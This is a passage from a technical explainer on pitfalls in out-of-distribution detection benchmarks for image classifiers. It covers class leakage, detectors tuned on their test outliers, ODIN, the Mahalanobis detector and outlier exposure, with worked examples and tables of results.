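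These results are hard to interpret because ImageNet-21k contains the outlier classes. Even its 1,000-class subset includes airliners, ambulances and many breeds of dog. When the transformer rejects a CIFAR-10 automobile as an outlier, it has probably already learned to recognise automobiles under another label during pretraining. Vaze and colleagues make a similar point about their own ImageNet tests, where a transformer did better than its accuracy predicted but had been pretrained on classes from the "unseen" group.

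This doesn't always matter, since a developer who wants to reject automobiles may not care how the network came to recognise them. But the result doesn't show that the network would do equally well on objects missing from its pretraining data. To test that, a researcher has to keep the unknown classes out of pretraining too. Vaze and colleagues did this for their bird, car and aircraft tests by pretraining on Places photographs, without labels.

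Even outliers close in meaning to the known classes are much easier to detect if we use the names or pictures of the outlier classes. Fort and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5% when given only the names of the known classes, and 94.7% when also given the names of the ten outlier classes. A pretrained transformer given one example image of each outlier class reached 98.7%. Providing this information about the outliers makes the task closer to ordinary classification.

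### A familiar class labelled as an outlier

A researcher looking for near outliers may mistakenly relabel one of the classifier's own classes as outliers. Balachandran found this mistake after getting a surprisingly bad result on a collection of scanned documents. The supposed outliers were memos, but the classifier had trained on memos, and the detector had learned from them what normal documents look like.

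The detector temporarily disables parts of a transformer, measures how the features change, and compares the changes with those for training documents. Its AUROC was 0.326, so it usually ranked memos as more familiar than the other test documents. That ranking was reasonable because the training data included memos. When Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

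To find similar leaks without retraining, Balachandran proposes comparing how well two methods separate the outliers from the known classes. The first is a simple classifier that has labels for both, and the second is the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no outlier labels. A leaked class should be easy to separate with labels, because the network has learned to recognise it, but hard to detect without them. The test flags a possible leak if the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the distance's AUROC is below 65%.

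Balachandran tried this test on CIFAR classifiers. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cat class. Removing the suspect class from the detector's reference data and measuring the change was more reliable. The better of the two distances had an AUROC of 25% to 78% with the class included and 81% to 100% without it.

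An audit of 24 standard combinations of classifier and outlier set raised one alarm, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outlier set. The alarm came from the difficulty of the pair, not from a leak, and the network's AUROC without labels was 63.5%. A transformer reached 91.9% on the same pair and raised no alarm, so the difficulty of these near outliers depends heavily on the network.

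A benchmark can be flawed even when the audit's test raises no alarm. The audit included CIFAR-10 classifiers evaluated on STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Most of those "outliers" therefore show known classes, but the test raised no alarm because it checks only whether outlier classes appear in the detector's reference data.

### When held-out classes overlap with known ones

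*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem with held-out classes. They pool nine of a dataset's ten classes as "normal", without using their labels, and test whether a detector finds the tenth unusual. On CIFAR-10, detectors using raw pixels ranked the held-out class as more normal than the known classes in 43% of cases. As with PixelCNN++ on SVHN, reversing the score would only make the detectors fail on other outliers instead.

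Their diagnostic is the share of each image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. The average was about 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, where reversals were less common, and 0.76 for CIFAR-10 pixels. Ten equally large classes mixed at random would give about 0.9, so pixel distances carry little information about what a CIFAR-10 image shows.

How hard a held-out class is to detect depends on both the class split and the representation. Vaze and colleagues averaged 93.6% on CIFAR-10's held-out classes with a trained classifier, whose features separate the known classes far better than pixels do. A poor result on a held-out class may therefore reflect the features more than how unusual the class is.

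Balachandran compared the two diagnostics on the 52 leaked and clean cases. The leak test separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, while the neighbour-based index of Ascárate and colleagues scored 0.52, no better than guessing. A leaked class usually forms its own cluster, so most of its neighbours share its label and the index stays low. But the comparison used only cases built to test for leaks. The index measures overlap between classes, which can make a test unreliable even when the outlier class was never in the training data.

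## May a detector be tuned on the outliers it is tested on?

MSP has no settings to tune, but many later detectors do. The papers that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, two of the best known, tuned these settings separately for each outlier dataset, using images from that dataset. They tested on different images from the same dataset, so a detector tested on house numbers had already been tuned on other pictures of house numbers.

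### How ODIN works

ODIN changes MSP in two ways. It first divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is ordinary softmax. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image logits of 6, 5 and 0, and another image 3, 1 and 0. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.84, so MSP ranks the first image as more unusual. Liang and colleagues show that at a very high temperature the ranking depends only on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. The gaps are 3.5 and 2.5, so the second image now ranks as more unusual. This helps with familiar images that resemble two known classes, such as a CIFAR-10 dog, which may get high logits for both "dog" and "cat" but a low one for "truck".

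ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class the classifier predicts, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. ODIN moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. (An adversarial attack does the opposite, to make the classifier wrong.) For small $\varepsilon$, the log probability rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images, so the change raises confidence more for them than for OOD images and widens the gap between the two groups. The OOD score is the negative of the top probability for the altered image.

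To choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images. For one CIFAR-10 network, this gave an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0014 for most outlier sets but 0 for cropped LSUN photographs. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1,000 for photographs and 1 for random noise. The published ODIN results for one network therefore come from several different detectors, and a developer could pick the right one only by knowing which outliers to expect.

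### How the Mahalanobis detector weights its layers

The full Mahalanobis detector calculates its distance $S_\ell$ at several layers of the network and adds up the results, giving each layer a weight:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, S_\ell(x)$$

Lee and colleagues set the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression, a simple method for learning to separate two labelled groups. They fitted it to in-distribution images and outliers from a validation set of 1,000 images for each pair of datasets. For the test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they had therefore used SVHN images of house numbers to learn which layers distinguish such images from CIFAR-10. They used the same validation set to choose the size of the detector's ODIN-style change to each image.

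A detector that learns a weight for each layer can adapt to the outliers it is tuned on more than ODIN can. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 better than the last layer did. The regression that sets the weights could therefore rely mostly on a layer that responds to the graininess of badly shrunken photographs.

A developer may have no outliers to tune on, so Lee and colleagues also tried a substitute. They made adversarial copies of in-distribution images with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, and tuned the detector to separate the originals from the copies. The table shows AUROC in percent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

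| Outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the test's outlier dataset | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test's outlier dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| LSUN | 75.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

On SVHN, ODIN's performance fell from far above MSP's to below it. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the Mahalanobis detector caught 41.9% of SVHN images, down from 91.9%.

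These are the largest drops in the paper. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the same type of network lost 3.6 points on SVHN and at most half a point on the other two sets. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method, tuned without outliers, maintains its performance and even beats ODIN tuned with them. Neither claim holds for SVHN or LSUN in the table. Some of the loss may come from the substitute, though, since adversarial images may be poor material for tuning.

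### Why the practice flatters a detector, and what can be said for it

Testing on fresh images from the same dataset shows whether a detector has memorised individual pictures, but not whether it has learned the dataset's peculiarities, because the fresh images share them.

Suppose a detector uses two layers, and house numbers look unusual only in the first and textures only in the second. Tuning on house numbers puts all the weight on the first layer, so the detector does well on other house numbers but misses textures. If a researcher retunes it on textures, it does well on those but misses house numbers. The average of the two good results looks excellent, but a developer can install only one version, which will miss one kind of outlier.

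The practice also makes comparisons unfair. Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their 2018 results directly with ODIN's because its settings "are tailored to each source of anomalies", whereas they had kept their test outliers unknown.

The best evidence for the practice comes from Liang and colleagues, who chose ODIN's settings on one outlier set and tested them on others. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 7.5% of shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, whether its settings were chosen on those photographs or on random noise. The worst choice of tuning set raised this to 14.9%, far below the 40.7% that MSP missed. If settings transfer this well, it hardly matters which outliers are used for tuning.

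The defence is weaker for the other network, a Wide ResNet. On cropped LSUN photographs, MSP missed 35.0% of the outliers, and ODIN missed 21.8% when tuned on the same dataset. When tuned on a different one, ODIN missed up to 31.3%, so at worst it lost most of its improvement over MSP. All of these tests used CIFAR-10, and the photographs came from only three collections. Some of the shrunken files shared the resizing flaw described earlier, which may be partly why settings transferred between them. The tests didn't include SVHN, where the adversarial substitute did worst.

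Some developers know what their outliers look like. The operators of a food-recognition app may have thousands of selfies from users, and can reasonably tune the detector on some of them and test it on others. This measures how well the detector handles selfies, but not how it would handle a photograph of a receipt.

### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test in which the outliers used for tuning and the outliers used for testing come from different datasets:

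1. Train a model on the source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Use a second dataset as validation outliers to choose all the detector's settings, including its threshold.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on source test images and outliers from a third dataset, giving the two groups equal weight so that guessing earns 50%.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

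The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels. They formed 308 combinations of three datasets, compared with 46 pairs in the usual kind of test. The study took more than 10,000 experiments.

Shafaei and colleagues got their clearest result from an ordinary network trained to tell the source dataset from the second dataset, which would not be expected to work on unknown outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. In general, two-dataset tests most overestimated the detectors with the most freedom to fit the validation outliers. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%, and the methods as a group ranged from 60% to 78%.

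Unlike AUROC, these accuracies depend on the threshold, which was fixed using the second dataset. Some of the drop may therefore come from a badly placed threshold rather than from the score.

### Tuning without outliers

Another remedy is to use no outliers at all. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and gave all the Mahalanobis detector's layers equal weight. That left only $\varepsilon$, which they chose by trying six values on in-distribution validation images $D_{\text{val}}$:

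$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} C(\tilde x)$$

$C$ is the detector's confidence that an image is familiar, which for ODIN is the top probability. The alteration is expected to raise confidence more for familiar images than for outliers, so the value that raises it most for familiar images should plausibly also widen the gap between the two groups, though this is not guaranteed.

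The table gives AUROC in percent for DenseNets. "Tuned" means tuned on the test's own outlier dataset, and "no outliers" means the procedure above.

| Known classes | Outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.8 | 85.6 | 97.2 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 85.2 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
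| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.5 | 89.6 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 98.5 | 90.1 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.2 | 92.9 | 99.3 | 98.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector lost little except on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. ODIN lost 6 to 8 points in four of the six tests. Hsu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, ODIN without outlier tuning had a lower AUROC than MSP on five of the six outlier sets of real photographs they tried.

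ODIN unexpectedly did better without tuning on two of the CIFAR-100 tests, but the comparison mixes two networks. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from Lee and colleagues, who had trained their own network. Liang and colleagues had reported 90.7% and 91.5% for tuned ODIN on the same two tests, which removes most of the apparent advantage.

Hsu and colleagues also proposed a new detector, which divides each class's score by a second learned quantity meant to track how familiar the image is. Without using outliers, it reached 95.9% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, close to the tuned Mahalanobis detector's result. But it requires changing the classifier's last layer, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished network.

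Zhang and colleagues list the paper by Hsu and colleagues among those that chose settings on test samples. Hsu and colleagues did use the same in-distribution images to choose $\varepsilon$ and to measure performance, but they did not use the test outliers to choose it. They chose from only six values, so reusing the images probably made little difference.

A compromise is to tune on validation outliers that differ from the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the one important setting of their method this way. In OpenOOD v1.5, the validation outliers share no classes with the test outliers, but they come from Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O, which also supply test outliers.

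### How much of a tuned result survives

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from seeing the outlier dataset it will be tested on. They split the in-distribution images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted each detector in two ways and tested both versions on the same images, $B$ and $t_b$:

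$$w(t) = \text{AUROC after fitting on } A \text{ and } t_a$$

$$h(t) = \text{AUROC after fitting on } A \text{ and } u_a \text{ for every other outlier dataset } u$$

The **inflation** is the average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\bigl(w(t) - h(t)\bigr)$$

Both versions learn from outliers, so the inflation measures the benefit of seeing this particular dataset rather than outliers in general. Lee and Kang used six outlier datasets with six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, and five outlier datasets with 11 public ImageNet networks.

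They fitted detectors of increasing flexibility. The simplest takes an image's distance to the nearest class average and subtracts $\alpha$ times the variance of its distances to all the class averages, where $\alpha$ is the only fitted constant. Another combines 13 summary numbers, such as the nearest distance and the energy score. The most flexible linear detector gives every feature its own weight. For comparison, a score they call VarRatio uses the same two distance quantities as the simplest detector but has no parameters to fit. All figures except the inflation are AUROC in percent.

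| Detector | CIFAR-100, $w$ | CIFAR-100, $h$ | Inflation | ImageNet, $w$ | ImageNet, $h$ | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio (nothing fitted) | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 |
| One constant | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 |
| 13 summary numbers | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 |
| All features | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 |

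On CIFAR-100, the linear fit to all the features seemed almost 14 points better than VarRatio when tested on outliers from a dataset it had been fitted to. On outliers from a dataset it hadn't seen, it was 6 points worse, so a developer would have done better not to fit anything. On ImageNet, its 9.8-point advantage shrank by about three quarters on unseen outliers. The difference between seen and unseen outliers is larger at a practical threshold. With 95% of in-distribution images accepted, the share of outliers missed rose from 26% on seen outliers to 80% on unseen ones on CIFAR-100, and from 5% to 35% on ImageNet.

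It would be wrong to subtract 20 points from every tuned result in the literature. Lee and Kang's series of fits includes neither ODIN nor the layer-weighted Mahalanobis detector, and the linear fit to all the features resembles Shafaei and colleagues' two-dataset classifier more than it resembles ODIN. Tuning ODIN's two settings is more like tuning the single constant, which inflated results only slightly even when Lee and Kang tuned it on the test's own outlier dataset.

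When they chose the constant once, on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation, and used it for every test, the inflation fell to 0.01 points on CIFAR-100 and −0.02 on ImageNet. The designated dataset is also one of the test sets, so the constant was still chosen using outliers from the same source as one set of test outliers. With only one number to choose, this overlap did no measurable harm. Choosing the constant this way also brought little benefit over VarRatio, as AUROC was 0.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points higher on ImageNet.

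### Why knowing the class makes it worse

The inflation depended more on the information the detector received than on the detector's size. It mattered in particular whether that information showed which known class an image was near. Lee and Kang tested the effect of size by feeding the same 13 summary numbers to larger and larger networks, since a detector with too many adjustable numbers can overfit, or fit chance patterns in its data. Going from 13 adjustable numbers to about 540,000 raised the inflation on ImageNet only from 1.94 to 3.55 points.

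An invented example shows why. A classifier has three classes, and we measure each image's distance to each class average. Ordinary images are at distance 1 from their own class and 10 from the other two. The outliers are house numbers, which are near the first class at distances (2, 9, 8), and textures, which are near the second at (9, 2, 8).

A linear detector separates two groups of images using the difference between their averages. With equal numbers of images in each class, the average ordinary image has distances (7, 7, 7). House numbers differ from it by (−5, 2, 1) on average, so a detector fitted on them flags images that are close to the first class and far from the second. Textures differ by (2, −5, 1), almost the reverse, so the detector ranks them as more normal than the average ordinary image.

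If we sort each image's distances from smallest to largest before giving them to the detector, ordinary images become (1, 10, 10) and both kinds of outlier become (2, 8, 9). The sorted distances no longer show which class an image is near, so whatever the detector learns from house numbers also applies to textures.

Lee and Kang ran this comparison on real networks. They gave one detector the sorted distances and another the same distances unsorted, along with the overall length of the feature vector. They reduced both inputs to 13 numbers by random projection so that the two detectors had equal numbers of weights. On CIFAR-100, the inflation was 5.65 points with sorted distances and 17.83 with unsorted ones. On ImageNet, it was 2.27 and 11.45. The inflation was larger with unsorted distances on all 17 networks.

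They also derived a formula for linear detectors. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average outlier in dataset $t$ and the average in-distribution image, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average difference for the other outlier datasets. A detector fitted on $t$ can point straight along $\Delta_t$, which separates the two groups by its full length, $\|\Delta_t\|$. A detector fitted on the other datasets points in their average direction and gets only $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$. The loss is therefore

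$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The formula measures lengths and angles relative to the spread of the data, and gives the loss on a scale that, unlike AUROC, doesn't level off near 100%. In the example, the sorted differences point in the same direction, so $\cos\theta_t$ is 1 and there is no loss. On the ImageNet networks, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. Across 274 combinations of input and network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. The formula assumes that outliers and ordinary images are spread in the same way, and it applies only loosely to nonlinear detectors.

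A researcher can compute both parts of the formula from the fitting data, and so estimate the inflation before running the second test. More varied outliers also reduce the inflation. On CIFAR-100, the detector with unsorted distances, this time at full width, had an inflation of 25.9 points when it learned from one other outlier dataset and 16.8 points when it learned from five. The inflation was still falling at five, but the benchmark had no more datasets to add.

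## Is it a fair test if the model was trained on other outliers?

Some researchers train the classifier itself on outliers, rather than only tuning a detector on them. In outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, researchers train the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a large collection of images from outside its classes, then test it on outliers from other datasets.

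The method is meant to help in cases like that of the cat-and-dog classifier, which had no reason to learn how airplanes differ from either animal. If training also includes pictures of many other things, the network has to learn some of those differences.

### One training step

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

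The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled images, which is low when the model gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. The second term is the loss on the auxiliary images $x'$, which is lowest when the model gives all $K$ classes the same probability. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a training step uses one image of each kind.

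1. The classifier gives a labelled picture of a cat probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The ordinary loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22.
2. It gives an auxiliary picture of a teapot probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The average of their negative logarithms is 2.18. The minimum would be log 3, or 1.10, with each probability at one third.
3. The total loss is 0.22 + 0.5 × 2.18 = 1.31.
4. The training algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce this total. For the cat picture, it pushes the cat logit up and the other two down. For the teapot, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $0.5\,(p_k - 1/3)$, so it pushes the cat logit down and the other two up.

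Real training uses batches. Li and colleagues, for example, used 128 labelled images and 256 auxiliary ones per step. After training, the developer no longer needs the auxiliary images and can use MSP as before.

### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each classifier normally and then fine-tuned a copy with outlier exposure, for 10 epochs in most of the image experiments. For the CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures from the web. They removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. To choose $\lambda$, they used noise and altered training images, such as pictures cut into 16 squares and shuffled.

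Average FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. FPR95 here is the percentage of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers when the classifier has to catch 95% of the real outliers.

Each average covers eight outlier sets, three of which are random noise or computer-generated blobs. For CIFAR-100, average FPR95 on those three fell from 50% to 14%. On the five sets of real photographs, it fell less than half as much, from 70% to 53%.

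The results also varied between pairs of datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Known classes | Test outliers | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

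Outlier exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, or a scene classifier detect new kinds of scene, which are both near-outlier tests. But it helped a Tiny ImageNet classifier a great deal in detecting new ImageNet classes, which are also near outliers. The auxiliary images in that test came from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet, with the ImageNet-1K images removed. The remaining classes probably included many that were closely related to the test classes.

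### Which auxiliary images help?

The variety of training outliers matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes, its average AUPR was 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for 30 classes and 85.3% for 50. Training with only 50,000 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as using the full collection.

Artificial outliers worked less well than real images. Adding noise to the training images made the classifier memorise the noise pattern but did not make it better at detecting anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried an earlier method that trains a generative network to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this raised average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real auxiliary images then raised it to 97.2%.

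Giving difficult outliers more weight in training improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made the classifier slightly worse at detecting noise.

### How separate must training and test outliers be?

As with tuning, using different images for training and testing isn't enough. If the test outliers are photographs of apples and the classifier was trained on other photographs of apples as outliers, it can pass the test by recognising apples.

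Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their auxiliary data but not other images of CIFAR's classes. The collection of 80 million web pictures presumably still contained many apples, which are a CIFAR-100 class, as well as dogs and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. If so, a CIFAR-10 classifier would have learned to be uncertain about some pictures of its own classes.

Zhang and colleagues found overlapping classes in the first version of OpenOOD too, and wrote that this had turned detection into a "trivial supervised classification problem". Version 1.5 therefore requires that training and test outliers have no classes in common. For the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They then used WordNet, a database of how words are related, to remove 203 classes relevant to CIFAR. The remaining 597 classes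 make up the auxiliary set TIN-597.

They also tested ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, with the other 800 classes as auxiliary data. They left out ImageNet-1K itself because they could not easily find auxiliary images that don't overlap with its test outliers. All figures below are percentages, and the near and far columns give AUROC.

| Known classes | Near: MSP | Near: OE | Far: MSP | Far: OE | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: OE |
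|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 | 95.06 | 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 | 77.25 | 76.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 | 86.37 | 85.82 |

Outlier exposure still helped on both CIFAR datasets after Zhang and colleagues removed the shared classes. The largest gain was 8 points, on near outliers for CIFAR-100. But on ImageNet-200, near outliers improved by only 1.5 points and far outliers got worse.

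Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The other is CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure had made almost no difference in 2018. If that was still true, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have risen by about 16 points to produce an average gain of 8.

TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, while CIFAR's pictures come from Tiny Images. A classifier could therefore learn to be uncertain about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph. This shortcut would help less in the ImageNet-200 test, because the known classes and the auxiliary images come from the same dataset. The small gain there is consistent with this explanation, although the tests also differ in image size and number of classes.

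Even when the training and test outliers come from separate classes and sources, outlier exposure gives a classifier information that ordinary training does not. This may be reasonable, since a developer can download varied images without knowing what outliers to expect. But if a method with auxiliary images beats one without them, the extra data may explain the difference. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, outlier exposure was only 2.1 points ahead of the best method without auxiliary images, which reached 92.68%.

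Comparing methods that use the same auxiliary images avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues list such methods as a separate group. Three other methods trained on TIN-597 had AUROCs between 77.07% and 80.95% on near outliers for CIFAR-100. Two of them did worse than plain MSP, so training on extra outliers does not guarantee a better result.

### After the withdrawal of Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn in 2020 by its creators, who asked researchers to stop using it because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels. Researchers therefore needed other auxiliary data. OpenOOD uses TIN-597, and others have used Tiny ImageNet, photographs of places or large web collections.

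The replacements differ from Tiny Images in more than size. CIFAR is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, so the original auxiliary images had the same source and resolution as the known classes. In the 2018 experiments, a model would therefore have gained less from the shortcut of telling images apart by their source than it does with TIN-597.

Results for "outlier exposure" from different papers may therefore come from classifiers trained quite differently. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 13.8% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.5% in the original paper. Both used the same type of network and fine-tuned it for 10 epochs. But Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary data, tested on different outliers and used the missed-outlier version of FPR95, so the difference doesn't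 show that either classifier is better.

### Does the advantage last at larger scale?

Wang and colleagues compared OOD detection with open-set recognition and found that outlier exposure was the best training method on small images. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 300,000 random images as auxiliary data, it raised MSP's average AUROC over six outlier sets from 93.41% to 98.57%.

They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers and tested them with the maximum logit as the score. Eight tests used new classes of ImageNet objects, birds, cars and aircraft. Two used altered ImageNet images, such as blurred photographs and drawings. Ordinary training had an average AUROC of 82.71%. Outlier exposure had 78.88% with photographs from Places as auxiliary data, and 71.51% with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. (The individual results they list average slightly higher, at 79.1%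 and 74.0%, but the order is the same.)

These averages combine different results. With Places as auxiliary data, outlier exposure did slightly better than ordinary training on new ImageNet classes, with an AUROC of 82.42% versus 80.28% on the easier classes and 75.58% versus 75.05% on the harder ones. It did much worse on birds, with 79.16% versus 88.29% on the easier species. It was also worse at flagging the altered images, but most researchers would want a detector to accept those.

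Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of the advantage to the choice of auxiliary images. For each test set, they measured the average distance from an outlier's features to those of its nearest auxiliary images:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\left(z_i, a_{i,k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of outliers, $z_i$ is the scaled feature vector of outlier $i$, and $a_{i,k}$ is that of its $k$-th nearest auxiliary image. Detection was worse where this distance was larger, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. The auxiliary set usually contained close matches for the test outliers in the small-image tests, but often didn't in the large-image tests.

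The training images and test outliers don't always have to be similar, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as auxiliary data, its FPR95 for detecting icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. This may be because house numbers look much alike, so a network can learn what they have in common from almost any contrasting images. ImageNet's classes are much more varied, and telling an unknown bird from a known one takes details that a network doesn't learn from photographs of places.

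### What does it cost in accuracy?

A classifier that learns to be uncertain about many images may become less accurate at its original task. Hendrycks and colleagues found little sign of this on CIFAR-10 test images. Fine-tuning with auxiliary images raised the error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on each dataset.

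Li and colleagues measured how outlier exposure affects accuracy under covariate shift. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without TIN-597 as auxiliary data, and averaged three runs of each. They tested the networks on STL-10, CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage such as blur, fog and JPEG compression to CIFAR-10's test images. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on these sets. The standard OOD test wouldn't reveal this loss because it includes no such images.

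The choice of auxiliary data may explain part of the loss. STL-10 and CINIC-10 both contain ImageNet photographs, so a classifier trained to be uncertain about shrunken ImageNet pictures might do badly on an ImageNet truck as well as an ImageNet teapot. This can't explain the whole loss, because CIFAR-10-C consists of altered CIFAR-10 images. An experiment with auxiliary images from several sources would help separate the two effects.

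Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most outlier sets but not on MNIST. They suggest that handwritten digits are too different from the natural photographs in TIN-597. A developer who chose outlier exposure for its average AUROC might therefore see no improvement in detecting a simple kind of outlier missing from the auxiliary data.

### Recent methods that still train on outliers

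Researchers have extended outlier exposure, for example by mixing auxiliary images with training images or by applying it to one-class detectors. Shen and colleagues argue that earlier methods focused too much on the logits. Their method, RecOE, uses the features.

RecOE learns two sets of directions in feature space, one that describes the features of known images and one that describes those of auxiliary images. It then measures how much of a new image's feature vector each set leaves unexplained. If these errors are $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{aux}}$, the OOD score, with higher values for more unusual images, is

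$$S(x) = E_{\text{in}}(x) - E_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

An image with errors of 0.1 and 0.6 scores −0.5 and looks familiar, while one with errors of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.5 and looks like an outlier. Training adjusts the network and both sets of directions together so that each set describes its own images well and the other set's images badly.

The table shows Shen and colleagues' averages for ImageNet-1K with four outlier sets. All figures are percentages, and FPR95 is the version that counts missed outliers. Mahalanobis++ is a post-hoc detector that scales the features before measuring distances. VPC is another 2026 method that trains on outliers.

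| Method | Trains on outliers? | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 75.23 | 76.67 | 68.72 |
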